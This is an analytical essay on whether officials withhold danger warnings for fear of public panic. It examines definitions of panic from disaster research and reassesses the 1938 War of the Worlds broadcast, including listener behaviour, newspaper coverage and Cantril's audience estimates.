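# Fear of public panic: the War of the Worlds broadcast, official secrecy and warnings about AI

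## What the avoid-panic theory claims

According to the avoid-panic theory, authorities know how bad a danger is but hide it because they expect the public to panic if told. People apply the theory to nuclear accidents, epidemics, terrorist attacks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Their usual example is the 1938 American radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which by popular account sent listeners fleeing from a Martian invasion. Some use the theory to accuse governments, while others mean it almost as praise because they think a responsible government should keep quiet. Both groups picture the public as unable to cope with bad news.

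In *Panic* (2002), the disaster sociologist Clarke found that picture in Hollywood films, in press reports of fires and crashes, and in the reassurances that politicians and managers give after a mishap. The rule against shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre depends on it too. When the theatre really is burning, the rule makes sense only on the assumption that the rush for the doors would kill more people than the fire. Clarke also argued that high-level decision-makers use the prospect of panic to justify withholding information from the public.

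### Four separate claims

The theory bundles together four claims:

1. A public that receives a warning panics.
2. Officials believe that it does.
3. Officials withhold warnings for that reason.
4. Withholding does less harm than telling.

Officials can withhold a warning out of fear of panic only if they fear panic. Apart from that, each of the theory's claims can be true or false regardless of the others.

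Here, a warning is a message that a specific danger may strike, with or without advice on what to do. Withholding means keeping back, delaying or softening information one has about a danger. An official who never received the information is not withholding it. People can withhold information even while making an announcement. Drury, Novelli and Stott (2013), in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, mention building managers and event stewards who announce a fire to their staff in code ("Inspector Sands") so that the public will not understand.

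Suppose an engineer tells the mayor of a valley town on Monday that the dam above it may fail within three days. The mayor pictures cars piled up on the only road out and people trampled on the bridge, and decides to say nothing until the engineer is certain. The dam fails on Wednesday night and forty people drown in their beds. People in the next town down the valley hear about the danger on Monday from a dam worker's cousin. They phone one another, argue about whether the story is true, pack, collect their grandparents and drive up the hill. Some leave dangerously late, but nobody is trampled. The avoid-panic theory correctly explains why the mayor withheld the warning, but it is wrong that the public would panic and that silence would do less harm.

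Much loose argument comes from confusing these claims. A person who learns that officials kept quiet for fear of panic may conclude that the fear was well founded, though the officials' silence is not evidence of how the public would have reacted. Someone who reads that panic is rare may wrongly conclude that nobody hides dangers to prevent it. Withholding a warning can be the better course even when no one would panic, for instance if the warning would reveal to an attacker what the police know. A warning could also cause a deadly panic and still save more people than silence would have.

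In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) described how a belief in panic leads to a policy of late warnings. On this view, if people cannot handle a threat rationally, officials should wait until the expected damage from the disaster is about as large as the expected damage from panic. Because the disaster is always uncertain while panic is assumed to be certain, that point comes at the last minute. This reasoning depends on the estimate of damage from panic. If that estimate is near zero, the only remaining reasons to wait are the other harms a warning could do, such as those from a false alarm.

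### Panic, fear and flight

Panic is the hardest of these terms to pin down, because writers use it for quite different things. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, sorts the uses into five:

- the panic attack that psychiatrists diagnose;
- mass hysteria, in which groups of people report physical symptoms that no medical cause explains;
- flight from a threat;
- moral panic, in which part of a population demands protection from a category of people whom it regards as dangerous;
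- a diffuse unease about the hazards of modern life.

Aguirre guesses that 5 per cent or less of the research literature on panic is about flight. That meaning of panic still matters most here, because flight is what officials supposedly fear when they hold back a warning.

Definitions of panic differ even when it refers to flight. The Oxford English Dictionary, as Clarke quotes it, defines it as an "excessive feeling of alarm or fear" that leads to unwise efforts to reach safety. CTIF's *Panic and Human Behavior in Fire & Emergency Situations* lists several others. Goldenson's definition requires terror, confusion and irrational behaviour. Johnson's requires only selfish competition that social and cultural constraints no longer control. Keating's has four elements: hope of escape through dwindling resources, contagion, aggressive concern for one's own safety, and irrational responses. The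 choice of definition affects how many people are counted as panicking. A man who calmly elbows his way past the queue for a fire exit panics by Johnson's definition but not by Goldenson's. The reverse is true of a terrified woman who runs in circles without getting in anyone's way.

In the avoid-panic theory, "panic" has to mean behaviour that could justify silence. Panic in this sense is flight or other self-protection driven by acute fear, in which people disregard others and social rules. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, gives the extreme case of parents who abandon their young children to save themselves.

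Fear alone does not count as panic. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, remarks that any sane person in great danger will be scared. In everyday speech, "panic" also implies wild flight, aimless running about or hysterical collapse, and suggests that the behaviour is irrational. Survivors often use the word for what they felt. Clarke cites a passenger on an American Airlines jet that slid off the end of the runway at Little Rock in 1999 and burst into flames. The passenger told investigators that "panic set in" once the plane had stopped. He then found a hole in the fuselage, widened it with several other men, and let a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. Alarm is milder than fear, and people who are alarmed stop what they are doing and try to find out more.

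People who run away are not necessarily panicking. Quarantelli and Dynes distinguish panic from ordinary flight by whether people keep to their usual social roles, including caring for others. They cite Drabek's study of a sudden evacuation in the Denver area in 1965, under an immediate threat of flood, in which 92 per cent of family members left together. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, points out that rushing for the exits of a burning building may be the only rational course.

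Mistaken action also differs from panic. A person who mistakes spilt powdered milk for anthrax and calls the police is wrong about the powder but responds sensibly to what they believe it is. Hindsight makes such errors look worse than they were. Mawson notes that observers usually decide afterwards that an event was a panic, especially if many people died, and that behaviour they consider excessive may not have seemed so to the people involved.

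It is fair to object that such a strict definition makes panic look rare, since few people abandon their children under any circumstances. Officials often worry about less extreme behavior. Before the date change of 2000, when many feared that computer systems would fail, Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money from the banks. John Koskinen, who chaired the president's commission on the problem, came to see overreaction as one of the largest remaining dangers. Clarke treats both concerns as examples of the panic myth, but a bank run need not involve terror or trampling. Each depositor may act sensibly, and together they may still empty the bank. Evidence that panic is rare does not show that bank runs, blocked roads or bare shelves are rare, so anyone who defends withholding information to prevent them is making a separate argument.

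### Where the idea of contagious panic comes from

Mass panic is panic that supposedly spreads through a crowd or population by contagion. The idea comes from crowd psychology and is older than disaster research. In *The Crowd* (1895), Le Bon held that people change merely by assembling. According to Aguirre, Le Bon was reacting to democracy and the labour movement, and he explained the change by suggestibility, contagion and regression. In this account, members of a crowd imitate one another, sink into a shared mental state and lose the ability to reason. Aguirre adds that Le Bon never discussed panic flight specifically. He treated every form of collective behaviour as a version of the crowd.

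The psychologist William McDougall applied this way of thinking to danger. In a 1920 passage quoted by Mawson, he wrote that a sudden threat can instantly turn any gathering into a crowd, as the instinct of fear seizes each man and he is "irresistibly impelled to save himself by flight". Drury and colleagues trace the notion of contagion in mass panic to the same work. Not all later sociologists agreed that a panic had any unity. Park and Burgess, whose 1924 textbook introduced American students to the subject, called panic "the crowd in dissolution", because people who are each trying to save themselves no longer share a purpose. In 1963 Neil Smelser defined panic as collective flight based on a hysterical belief.

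Officials who believe that fear is contagious have a strong reason to keep alarming news secret. If a few frightened people can spread their fear to everyone else, it hardly matters how many would have taken the news calmly, and the only safe course is to withhold the news. If fear does not spread this way, people's reactions depend much more on what they know and can do, and more information might well help.

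E. L. Quarantelli, who later co-founded the Disaster Research Center, offered a different definition in 1954. As Aguirre reports it, people in a panic disregard their ordinary social relationships and stop acting in the groups to which they already belong. The definition concerns how people treat one another, which an observer can check. Quarantelli called this behaviour nonsocial rather than antisocial, because the person who panics runs without thought for others but does not set out to hurt them. The definition does not require fear to spread from one person to another. In his later survey of the field, Quarantelli reported that researchers believed very few onlookers get caught up in panic flight, even in extreme cases.

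He still kept much of the older picture, since his panicking person was non-rational and self-centred, and critics disputed both points. Researchers who studied fires and disasters replied that the behaviour makes sense to the people inside. Aguirre objects that most studies of evacuation find deep concern for the welfare of others. That seems to me an objection more to calling such flight common than to the definition, which may be sound even if it describes something rare. Feinberg and Johnson, whose complaint Aguirre also reports, asked whether "mass panic" means a number of individuals who each panic or a property of the crowd itself. The difference matters in practice. If ten people in a crowd of a thousand panic, a head count gives ten, but according to the contagion theory that number should soon grow.

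Quarantelli came to doubt that the term "panic" was worth keeping. He told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would struggle to find more than a very few marginal instances of anything that could be called panic. Aguirre would rather keep the term and compare different types of panic. A test of the avoid-panic theory needs the term in any case, because panic is the reaction expected of the public.

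### What evidence would bear on each claim

Whether people panic when warned should be judged by their observed behaviour, including how many left, with whom, how quickly, and whether they helped or shoved others. Newspaper reports of panic are poor evidence, and so is a survivor's use of the word. Vivid cases also need to be compared with the number of people who had the same warning and behaved well. Clarke concedes that no full survey of disasters exists, so the claim that panic is rare rests on many case studies and the judgement of the people who made them, rather than on a statistical rate. Even with better counting, if officials give warnings when they expect calm and keep silent when they expect panic, the record will contain few of the cases in which panic was most likely.

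Evidence of what officials believe about panic comes from surveys and their own statements. (Clarke and Caron Chess later included the fear that the public will panic in what they called elite panic.) Drury and colleagues surveyed 448 people in Britain, including 115 police officers, 120 football stewards and 46 civilian safety professionals, with students and other members of the public for comparison. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale, and a group counted as agreeing if its average was significantly above the midpoint. The stewards, students and public agreed with the general statements that crowds panic in emergencies, while the police and safety professionals neither agreed nor disagreed. All five groups agreed that emergency crowds are subject to contagion. However, one of the three statements used to measure belief in contagion was that false rumours spread easily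 through a crowd, which a person can accept without believing that panic is contagious.

Showing that officials withhold warnings because they fear panic requires records of their decisions: what they knew, when they knew it, whom they told, and what reason they gave at the time. Evidence that they believe in panic is not enough. Koskinen voiced his worry in public, but that does not show that he withheld anything. Drury and colleagues also asked whether it is best to give out only minimal information about a danger, but respondents were making recommendations on a questionnaire and might act differently in a real fire. Stated motives also need scrutiny. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, representatives of the utility did not tell the public or even government officials how serious the situation was, because they were trying to "ease the level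 of panic and concern". But a company has other reasons to play down an accident at its own plant, and fear of panic is one of the more respectable reasons it can give.

Testing whether withholding a warning does less harm than giving one requires comparing deaths, injuries and losses in places that were warned with those in similar places that were warned late or not at all. The comparison is rarely straightforward, because officials tend to give the most urgent warnings about the worst dangers, so a simple count could make warnings seem to cause deaths. It also has to cover enough time to include slow effects such as lost trust. Clarke's example is the US Army's programme to destroy its chemical weapons. Army representatives said that none of the chemicals could escape. When mustard gas and sarin did escape, the representatives said that nobody had been in danger. Researchers at the University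 of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Clarke fears that such people may not believe the Army in a serious release, which is plausible but untested, since no such release has happened so far.

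## The 1938 broadcast, its listeners and the newspapers

CBS aired the radio play *The War of the Worlds* at 8 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 30 October 1938, and some listeners mistook it for news. The play gave them what was in effect a false warning, including evacuation routes, so their behaviour is directly relevant to the claim that the public panics when warned. But much of what people believe about that night comes from newspapers that went to press within hours of the play.

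### The hour on air

The play was an episode of *The Mercury Theatre on the Air*, an unsponsored weekly series of literary adaptations that Orson Welles, then 23, directed and narrated. Howard Koch had six days to turn H. G. Wells's 1898 novel into a script. Koch (1970) recalled in *The Panic Broadcast* that the producer, John Houseman, told him to write it as news bulletins. Koch chose the landing site by closing his eyes and putting a pencil down on a map of New Jersey. The pencil landed on Grovers Mill, close enough to Princeton for him to include an observatory and an astronomer.

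An announcer opened the hour by naming the network, the theatre company and the novel. Welles read a short prologue about cool, distant minds watching the earth. A weather forecast followed, then dance music from a New York hotel. Moments later a bulletin interrupted the music to report explosions of gas on Mars. The band resumed, then another bulletin led to an interview with Professor Pierson of Princeton, who put the odds against intelligent life on Mars at a thousand to one. Soon an announcer reported that a huge flaming object had fallen on a farm at Grovers Mill.

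The reporter Carl Phillips described the scene there and interviewed the farmer, who rambled. Phillips then held his microphone towards a humming metal cylinder. The cylinder opened and a creature came out. When policemen approached under a white flag, it burned them, and the fire spread towards the crowd. Phillips stopped mid-sentence. After a silence, an announcer blamed a problem with the field transmission, and piano music followed.

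From then on, events in the play moved faster than they could have in reality. The militia attacked and a Martian machine wiped it out, the Secretary of the Interior appealed for calm, artillery and bombers failed, and poisonous smoke drifted towards Newark. Houseman later pointed out that the time from the first meteorite to the fall of New York was under forty minutes. Listeners with a watch could also have noticed a wrong time early in the play. In the printed script, Phillips reads out a telegram that gives the time as 9:15 p.m., a quarter of an hour after the programme was due to end.

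In the play, a reporter on a Manhattan roof described five machines wading across the Hudson, then coughed and fell silent. A lone radio operator asked whether anyone was on the air. The announcer broke in only after this, to say that this was a CBS presentation of a play. Welles's team had pushed this break back about ten minutes to fit in the action. According to Houseman, the CBS producer Davidson Taylor left the studio at 8:32 to take a telephone call and came back four minutes later, pale, with orders to interrupt the play at once. The planned break was by then less than a minute away.

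The second half was hard to mistake for news. Pierson, now a survivor, wandered through the ruins, argued with a militiaman who dreamed of using Martian weapons to rule, and found that Earth's germs had killed the invaders. Welles signed off by comparing the show to putting on a sheet, jumping out of a bush and saying "Boo!"

### Why it could pass for news

During the Munich crisis, which had ended only a month earlier, networks had broken into programmes for weeks with news of Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia, and American listeners had learned to treat interruptions as important. Welles's cast imitated the form closely. Frank Readick, who played Phillips, prepared by replaying a radio reporter's horrified account of the Hindenburg airship fire. The fire had also happened in New Jersey, as had the kidnapping of the Lindbergh baby, another of the decade's great radio stories. The Daily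 Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015), a review of the historian A. Brad Schwartz's book *Broadcast Hysteria*, lists these coincidences among Schwartz's reasons for thinking the play credible. It also mentions the seconds of dead air after Phillips's last words.

CBS's lawyers asked for about 28 changes to make the script less convincing. The Hotel Biltmore became the fictional Park Plaza, and the New Jersey National Guard became the "State Militia". The changes had little effect, and members of the Guard still rang their armouries that night to ask where to mobilise. The script kept real towns, roads and rivers, as well as a Secretary of the Interior. Louis Winkler of the Bronx, who tuned in halfway through, told the New York Times that the officials' names and titles had convinced him. *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), a National Archives article on the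 letters about the broadcast, adds that listeners could easily picture the places and that the characters' disbelief matched their own.

Many of these people feared an enemy attack, not Martians. Callers to the police spoke of gas, bombs and enemy planes over the Hudson. Someone who tuned in late, or heard the story from a neighbour, could leave out the Martians and take it for the start of a war that newspapers had been predicting for months.

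CBS told listeners across its full network four times that the play was fiction, at the beginning, before the middle break, after it and at the end. More than half an hour passed between the first two notices, from the opening words to the fall of New York, and all the realistic material fell within that gap. Potter reports surveys in which 40 to 50 per cent of listeners had tuned in late. She explains this partly by people turning over from Edgar Bergen's comedy on NBC, although Schwartz found very few frightened listeners who had done so. Latecomers missed the first notice, and anyone who ran out of the house before the break missed the other three. The New York Times wrote the next morning that listeners had "ignored" the later announcements, which is unfair to those who never heard them.

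The network repeated at 10:30, 11:30 and midnight that the entire story was fictitious. It told the press that it had made five announcements after the show.

### What frightened listeners did

Most of the frightened people in the record made telephone calls. The New York Times's front-page report of 31 October, which Koch reprints, gives 875 calls to the paper's switchboard, more than 300 to Brooklyn police headquarters, more than 200 to the police in East Orange and more than 100 in Maplewood. Potter repeats an estimate of over 2,000 calls to New York's police headquarters in fifteen minutes. A switchboard could easily jam without the whole city being in uproar, since only eight men were answering at Brooklyn headquarters and thirteen in Manhattan. When asked later, some New Jersey newspapers and police forces said calls had risen no more than 40 per cent above normal.

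Many callers wanted to know whether the reports were true. Others believed them and asked whether the cellar or the roof was safer in a gas raid, whether to close the windows, and whether the police had spare gas masks. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell seems right to regard ringing the police or a newspaper as a rational response to alarming news. But Trenton's city manager complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator of American broadcasting, that the calls had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours.

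The Times reported that hundreds of doctors and nurses who believed the reports had called the Newark police to volunteer. A man in California wanted to know where he could enlist against the invaders. Thirty men and women came to one Harlem police station, and twelve to another, to say that they had packed their household goods and would leave if the police told them where to go. Callers in Queens said the same. Officials at a Manhattan bus terminal prepared to change their New Jersey schedule but held off until someone could confirm the news.

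Potter describes many listeners who were frightened at first and then looked outdoors, tried another station or found the play in the newspaper's programme listings. Checking did not always end the fear. One man told a Bronx patrolman that he had gone up to his roof and could see the smoke of the bombs drifting towards New York. The police operator in East Orange, who knew nothing of the play, tried to ring Newark for an explanation but could not get through because frightened callers had tied up the lines. Anyone who half believed in an attack must have taken a dead line as further evidence of one.

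A smaller number of people left home. In Newark more than twenty families from a single block rushed out with wet cloths over their faces, and some began loading furniture onto cars. A barman in West Orange sent out his six customers, closed the tavern and drove to rescue his wife and children. Schwartz opens his book with a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets. Samuel Tishman of Riverside Drive told the Times he had found hundreds of people in the street "in panic". Most of them ran towards Broadway, until taxi drivers who had heard the whole programme explained it.

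The crowd Tishman described is the closest thing in these reports to mass panic, and its fear was evidently real. But panic in the strict sense also requires people to disregard others. Neither Tishman nor Winkler, who ran into a Bronx street with scores of neighbours, mentioned anyone shoving or abandoning a companion. The barman deserted his customers, but he did so for the sake of his family. The play included an evacuation, so several people were doing what they thought the news had told them to do. The worst case in the Times report is second-hand. A man told the Mount Vernon police that his brother, who had been ill in bed listening to the broadcast, had got into a car and disappeared.

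Concrete, a town of about 1,000 people in the mountains of Washington State, lost power during the play. MyNorthwest's *When 'War of the Worlds' brought a small Washington town* (2018) attributes the failure to a thunderstorm and an exploding transformer. According to HistoryLink's *Radio broadcast of War of the Worlds panics Seattle and the nation*, some listeners fainted, some took their families and headed for the hills, and some of the men fetched guns. The telephones failed too, so residents could not ring relatives or neighbours to check, and anyone with a mains radio missed the rest of the play, including its closing notice. HistoryLink relies on Seattle newspapers from the following morning, which had little time to establish how many residents had done any of these things. Even if every detail is right, Concrete was unlike almost every other town, because its residents had apparent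 evidence of an attack besides the broadcast itself.

### When reassurance failed

Some listeners took official reassurances as a sign of concealment. Jack Paar, later a famous television host, was the announcer on duty at the CBS station in Cleveland. He told callers, and then the station's whole audience, that the world was not coming to an end, and asked when he had ever lied to them. Callers accused him of "covering up the truth". In Jersey City, callers kept asking whether the reports were true even after the police had told them they were fiction, because they no longer knew whom to believe.

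Koch reports something similar from interviews after the broadcast. When the scientists, soldiers and cabinet secretary in his script assured the audience that everything was under control, listeners who believed the broadcast concluded that the truth was worse. Koch also suggests that the US Air Force may have played down sightings of flying saucers because it remembered the panic over his play. This is the avoid-panic theory with the broadcast as its evidence, but Koch offers nothing to show that the Air Force reasoned this way.

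These stories are weak evidence that reassurance backfires in general, because Koch's plot had taught the audience to distrust it. Pierson dismisses life on Mars shortly before the Martians land, and an officer boasts of his infantry just before a machine destroys it. By the time a radio announcer said that all was well, listeners who had followed the play that far had heard events prove every confident official wrong within minutes.

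### The letters

Letters give a view of the audience that did not pass through a newsroom. Potter gives the counts for three recipients.

| Recipient | Letters | Favourable to the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| CBS's main station, New York | 1,770 | 1,086 (61 per cent) |
| Mercury Theatre | 1,450 | 91 per cent |
| FCC | more than 600 | about 40 per cent |

Across all three rows, roughly seven letters in ten approved of the broadcast. The rows differ because listeners who enjoyed the play tended to write to the actors, while those who wanted somebody punished tended to write to the FCC. A man in Meadville, Pennsylvania, telegraphed the FCC that shock and hysteria had put his wife and several other women to bed. A correspondent from Aberdeen, South Dakota, told the commission that he had neither jumped out of the window nor broken an arm in retreat, and had "sat serenely entertained".

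Schwartz read nearly 2,000 surviving letters to Welles and the FCC. About 27 per cent, or some 500, came from people who had been frightened by the play or had seen others frightened. He concluded that the broadcast had briefly misled a significant part of its audience, but that few of those people fled or otherwise panicked. The percentage can't be applied to listeners as a whole, because frightened people may have been more likely to write, or less likely if they were embarrassed.

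Some complainants may not have heard the play at all. Salon's *America's original fake-news outrage* (2015), an extract from Schwartz's book, quotes an Ohio father who called it the "Martian Adventurers" programme and mainly complained about the thrillers that made his son sleepwalk. Schwartz argues that letters like this made the play seem more upsetting than it was. Of the 24 letters he found that were definitely from people under eighteen, 19 showed no sign of fright. A twelve-year-old in Illinois told the FCC that he had enjoyed the first half but had to switch it off because his mother and sister were scared.

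### How the story grew

At 8:48, before the play had ended, the Associated Press, the news agency that supplied most American papers, told editors that listeners' queries about a deadly meteor in New Jersey were the result of a studio dramatisation. That left the listeners' reaction to report, late on a Sunday evening when newsrooms had few reporters. The agency's bureaus sent in whatever they had heard, and papers across the country printed these reports together.

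Koch reprints such a collection of incidents from the New York Daily News. In Pittsburgh a man came home to find his wife holding a bottle of poison. In Indianapolis a woman ran into a church shouting that New York was destroyed, and the congregation went home. Five students fainted at a college in North Carolina. A man who was in Reno to divorce his wife set off eastwards to help her. Each item may be true, but together they don't show how common such behaviour was. Twenty incidents from twenty cities can make the whole country seem terrified, even if almost everyone else in those cities stayed calm.

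Newspapers made broader claims in their headlines and opening paragraphs than the details in their stories supported. The Daily News described "almost unbelievable scenes of terror" as far west as San Francisco, where the evidence consisted of telephone calls. The Times reported a wave of mass hysteria throughout the nation, but its story was mostly about New York and New Jersey. But Ben Gross, the radio editor of the Daily News, recalled in his memoir that New York's streets were nearly deserted as he went to the studio that night.

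Some of the most serious reports could not be confirmed later. The Times reported that fifteen people were treated for shock and hysteria at a Newark hospital. Researchers working for the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril found that a Newark hospital had admitted nobody for shock during the broadcast, and hospitals in New York City reported no extra admissions. Both accounts may be true, because a hospital can treat people without admitting them. Reporters who questioned Houseman and Welles that night asked about a fatal stampede, traffic deaths and suicides. No record has turned up of anyone dying by suicide, and nobody could verify a heart attack that the Washington Post reported. Even Koch, who believed in the panic and wrote of numerous injuries, conceded that no one had died.

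American newspapers printed at least 12,500 articles about the broadcast within three weeks, although it left the front pages after a few days. Much of the later coverage concerned what to do about radio. On the night of the broadcast, Senator Clyde Herring of Iowa announced that he would propose a censorship board for radio programmes. The Legal Genealogist's *In Grover's Mill, New Jersey* (2018) cites a headline from the next day's Evening Star in Washington about possible federal control of "horror radio plays". The Detroit Free Press supported government action if nothing else would clean up radio.

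Salon's extract explains that Herring's real concern was crime and horror in children's programmes, and the broadcast gave him a stronger argument. Schwartz calls this a moral panic over radio. Herring never introduced his bill. The 1934 law that created the FCC forbade it to censor programmes, and the commission punished neither Welles nor CBS.

### Whether newspapers were attacking a rival

In October 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in the online magazine Slate that newspapers had lost advertising to radio during the Depression and used exaggerated coverage of Welles's play to persuade advertisers and regulators that broadcasters were irresponsible. Technoccult's *War of the Worlds New York Times headline* (2013) reproduces the central passage of their article.

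There is good evidence that newspaper people resented radio as a source of news. *Editor & Publisher*, the industry's trade journal, responded to the broadcast by warning of "incomplete, misunderstood news" from a medium that had yet to prove itself competent. A *New York Times* editorial, "Terror by Radio", reproached broadcasters. Welles said in 1983 that the public's outrage had soon vanished, while the papers kept pretending to be furious for days.

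Other newspapers fit the theory badly. In an editorial of 1 November that Koch reprints, the New York World-Telegram opposed strict government censorship and preferred a free radio that made occasional blunders. A paper that wanted regulators to rein in its competitor would have had no reason to print that. The Hearst papers asked broadcasters to police themselves so that the government would not have to. The Chicago Tribune blamed the listeners and insulted their intelligence. According to EBSCO's analysis of his front-page report in the Daily News, George Dixon held neither CBS nor Welles responsible, though he repeatedly mentioned radio's power to cause alarm.

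Critics have also questioned whether the rivalry was still fierce. Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the Skies* (2013) argues that the war between press and radio was largely over by 1938 and suggests that editors simply had a great story. Schwartz points out that newspaper circulation had risen along with radio's popularity. This only partly answers Pooley and Socolow, who were writing about advertising revenue, which a newspaper can lose to radio even while selling more copies.

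Haste explains most of the first morning's coverage, without any motive to discredit radio. Reporters had only a few hours, telephone lines were jammed, and callers were frightened and repeating what they had heard. Police officers and telephone companies, who had no quarrel with radio, described the same flood of calls. So did NBC, a radio network whose switchboards were swamped even though it had not carried the play. CBS's own statement acknowledged hundreds of mistaken callers. The Times printed that statement, along with the play's opening announcement and its listing in the paper, which a newspaper campaigning against a competitor would be unlikely to do. On 2 November the Australian newspaper The Age, which had no American advertisers to win back from radio, told its readers that the wave of terror was unprecedented in the United States.

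The rivalry theory better explains the editorials of the following days, when editors had time to decide what the story meant. A proper test would have to compare exaggeration in papers that owned radio stations with exaggeration in papers that did not. Resentment of radio cannot explain why the tale lasted, because broadcasters repeated it too. CBS dramatised the panic for television in 1957 and featured it prominently in its 75th-anniversary celebrations in 2003. Welles, who had privately fumed at the newspapers' exaggerations, later told people there had been wailing in the streets from Nashville to Minneapolis.

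## How many listeners were frightened, in 1938 and in later broadcasts

The incidents that newspapers collected cannot show how many Americans were frightened. The usual estimate, about a million, comes from Hadley Cantril's book *The Invasion from Mars*, published in March 1940. Cantril multiplied three numbers: how many people heard the play, what share of them took it for news, and what share of those were frightened. He took the numbers from surveys that differed a good deal in timing and in whom they reached.

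### The surveys behind the number

The ratings company C. E. Hooper happened to be telephoning households on the evening of the broadcast. According to the Library of Congress (2016), it sampled 5,000 households, of which about 2 per cent, or roughly a hundred, had the play on. The blog TYWKIWDBI (2015) quotes the question as "To what programme are you listening?" A small audience was to be expected, since the Mercury Theatre was competing with the most popular programme of the week. Hooper's is the only survey of the broadcast whose answers could not have been affected by memory or the next day's headlines, but it did not measure how listeners felt.

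The sample was large enough that the true share among the households Hooper could reach was probably between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. A larger source of error is that most American homes had no telephone in 1938, so the survey left them out. Each call also recorded a single moment, so a family that turned to the play ten minutes later was not counted. In Prologue Magazine, Potter mentions people who tuned in only because neighbours or relatives had rung to tell them about the Martians. These people were among the likeliest to believe what they heard, and a call early in the hour would have missed them.

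Frank Stanton, a CBS researcher who later became the network's president, heard the climax of the play on his car radio as he hurried to the office. According to Pooley and Socolow's *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (2013), he then wrote a questionnaire and rang the Hooper Holmes Company in Atlanta, which carried out personal interviews for insurers and was separate from C. E. Hooper's firm. Its interviewers started work the next morning and did not rely only on telephones. Stanton planned the sample by economic class and by whether people lived in town or country.

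In theory this was the best of the surveys, but CBS never published it. Stanton had suspected from the start that people would accuse the network of stirring up the population, so his interest in the answer was professional as well as scientific. His results reached the public mainly through Cantril, who relied on them when he wrote about education.

The American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling organisation, asked about the play about six weeks after it aired. By then the papers had printed thousands of articles about it, and people who had only read about the play could easily believe, or claim, that they had heard it. The poll's estimate of the audience was much larger than the one from Hooper's calls. Cantril needed the poll because it also asked whether listeners had believed the play and how they had felt, which Hooper's calls did not.

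Cantril's own team belonged to the Princeton Radio Research Project, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. About a week after the broadcast, its interviewers began speaking to 135 people, more than 100 of whom were chosen because they were already known to have been upset by the play. Time's *Radio*, a review of the book, explains that most of the interviews took place near Princeton to save money, which also put them near the imaginary landing site. A sample chosen this way can show how people behaved when frightened, but not how many listeners were frightened.

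The team also mailed a questionnaire to about 1,000 people across the country and asked radio station managers about local reactions, according to the University of Sydney's blog summary, *The Invasion from Mars, a Study in the Psychology of Panic*.

### How Cantril reached 1.2 million

Cantril estimated that 6 million people heard the play, that 1.7 million of them took it for news and that 1.2 million were frightened. Believers were therefore about 28 per cent of the audience, and about 70 per cent of the believers were frightened:

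6,000,000 × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1,200,000

By this estimate, one listener in five was frightened. The figures also imply that about 500,000 people believed the news but were not frightened by it. Retellings of the story leave this group out.

According to a Fedora Lounge internet forum post that goes through the book's arithmetic, Cantril reached his audience figure by splitting the difference between Hooper's rating and the Gallup poll, then took the numbers of believers and frightened people from the poll. Splitting the difference is reasonable only if both measurements are about equally good and err in opposite directions. Hooper's rating was a count made on the night, while the Gallup poll depended on what people remembered of a famous event. Cantril nevertheless wrote that "at least" six million had listened, as if the compromise were a minimum.

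An audience of six million was about 4.6 per cent of a population of some 130 million, more than twice the 2 per cent that Hooper found. Applying Hooper's share to the whole population gives an audience of about 2.6 million, which may still be too high because not everyone in a house with the radio on is listening. The table below applies Cantril's one in five to three audience sizes. Its last two columns show the results if only half or a quarter of the people he counted as frightened really were. Those two fractions are illustrations and do not come from any survey.

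| Audience | Frightened, at one in five | If half of these were really frightened | If a quarter were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1,200,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| 4 million | 800,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 2.6 million | 520,000 | 260,000 | 130,000 |

Shrinking the audience in this way assumes that people who wrongly claimed to have listened gave the same answers as real listeners, and they may not have. Suppose 100 people told Gallup's interviewers that they had heard the play, and 20 of them said it had frightened them. If 50 of the 100 had only read about it, and all of those 50 said they had known it was fiction, then the audience halves but the number of frightened listeners is still 20. If instead most of the 20 had only read about the play in the newspapers, the true number could be close to zero. The totals don't show which of these errors was more common.

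The table's last two columns are there because of how Cantril described his result. As part of his case that the panic is a media myth, W. Joseph Campbell (2010) points out that the 1.2 million were people who had been "frightened," "disturbed," or "excited." A good thriller is supposed to excite people. But I think the objection is weaker than it looks, because Cantril was counting people who had taken the play for news. Someone who believed that an invader was burning New Jersey, and afterwards called himself excited, was probably not just enjoying the show. Still, "disturbed" is milder than "frightened," and people could have felt any of the three without fleeing.

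Schramm (1960) reprinted Cantril's own summary of the book in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. In places, Cantril distinguished fright from panic. He began by writing that "thousands of Americans" became panic-stricken, and on the next page he wrote that at least a million people were "frightened or disturbed". But between these statements he described people all over the country praying, crying and "fleeing frantically". He did not say how many, so a reader could easily suppose that the million had fled.

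Time's reviewer confused being frightened with acting on it, writing that 1,200,000 listeners "ran for the exits", looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. According to the publisher's summary of Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), at least a million listeners were frightened, but only several thousand were so terrified that they ran into the street, drove away or called the police to ask how to escape. If these figures are roughly right, well under one in a hundred frightened listeners did any of these things.

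Percentages were misreported in the same way. Time reported that 80 per cent of those who heard the play in the South were scared, and 72 per cent in the states of the northern Midwest. Those can hardly be shares of everyone who heard it, since the national figures work out at 20 per cent. They look more like shares of the people who believed it, about 70 per cent of whom were scared nationally. Leaving out the words "and believed" makes it seem that most of the audience was scared, when the national share was about a fifth.

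### A study that began with its conclusion

Cantril treated the reaction as mass hysteria before he had much evidence. On 2 November, three days after the broadcast, Princeton's student newspaper advertised his lecture on the "aspects of mob behavior" that the program had brought out. His grant proposal of 21 November was titled "Proposed Study of 'Mass Hysteria'", and the project's staff kept using that name.

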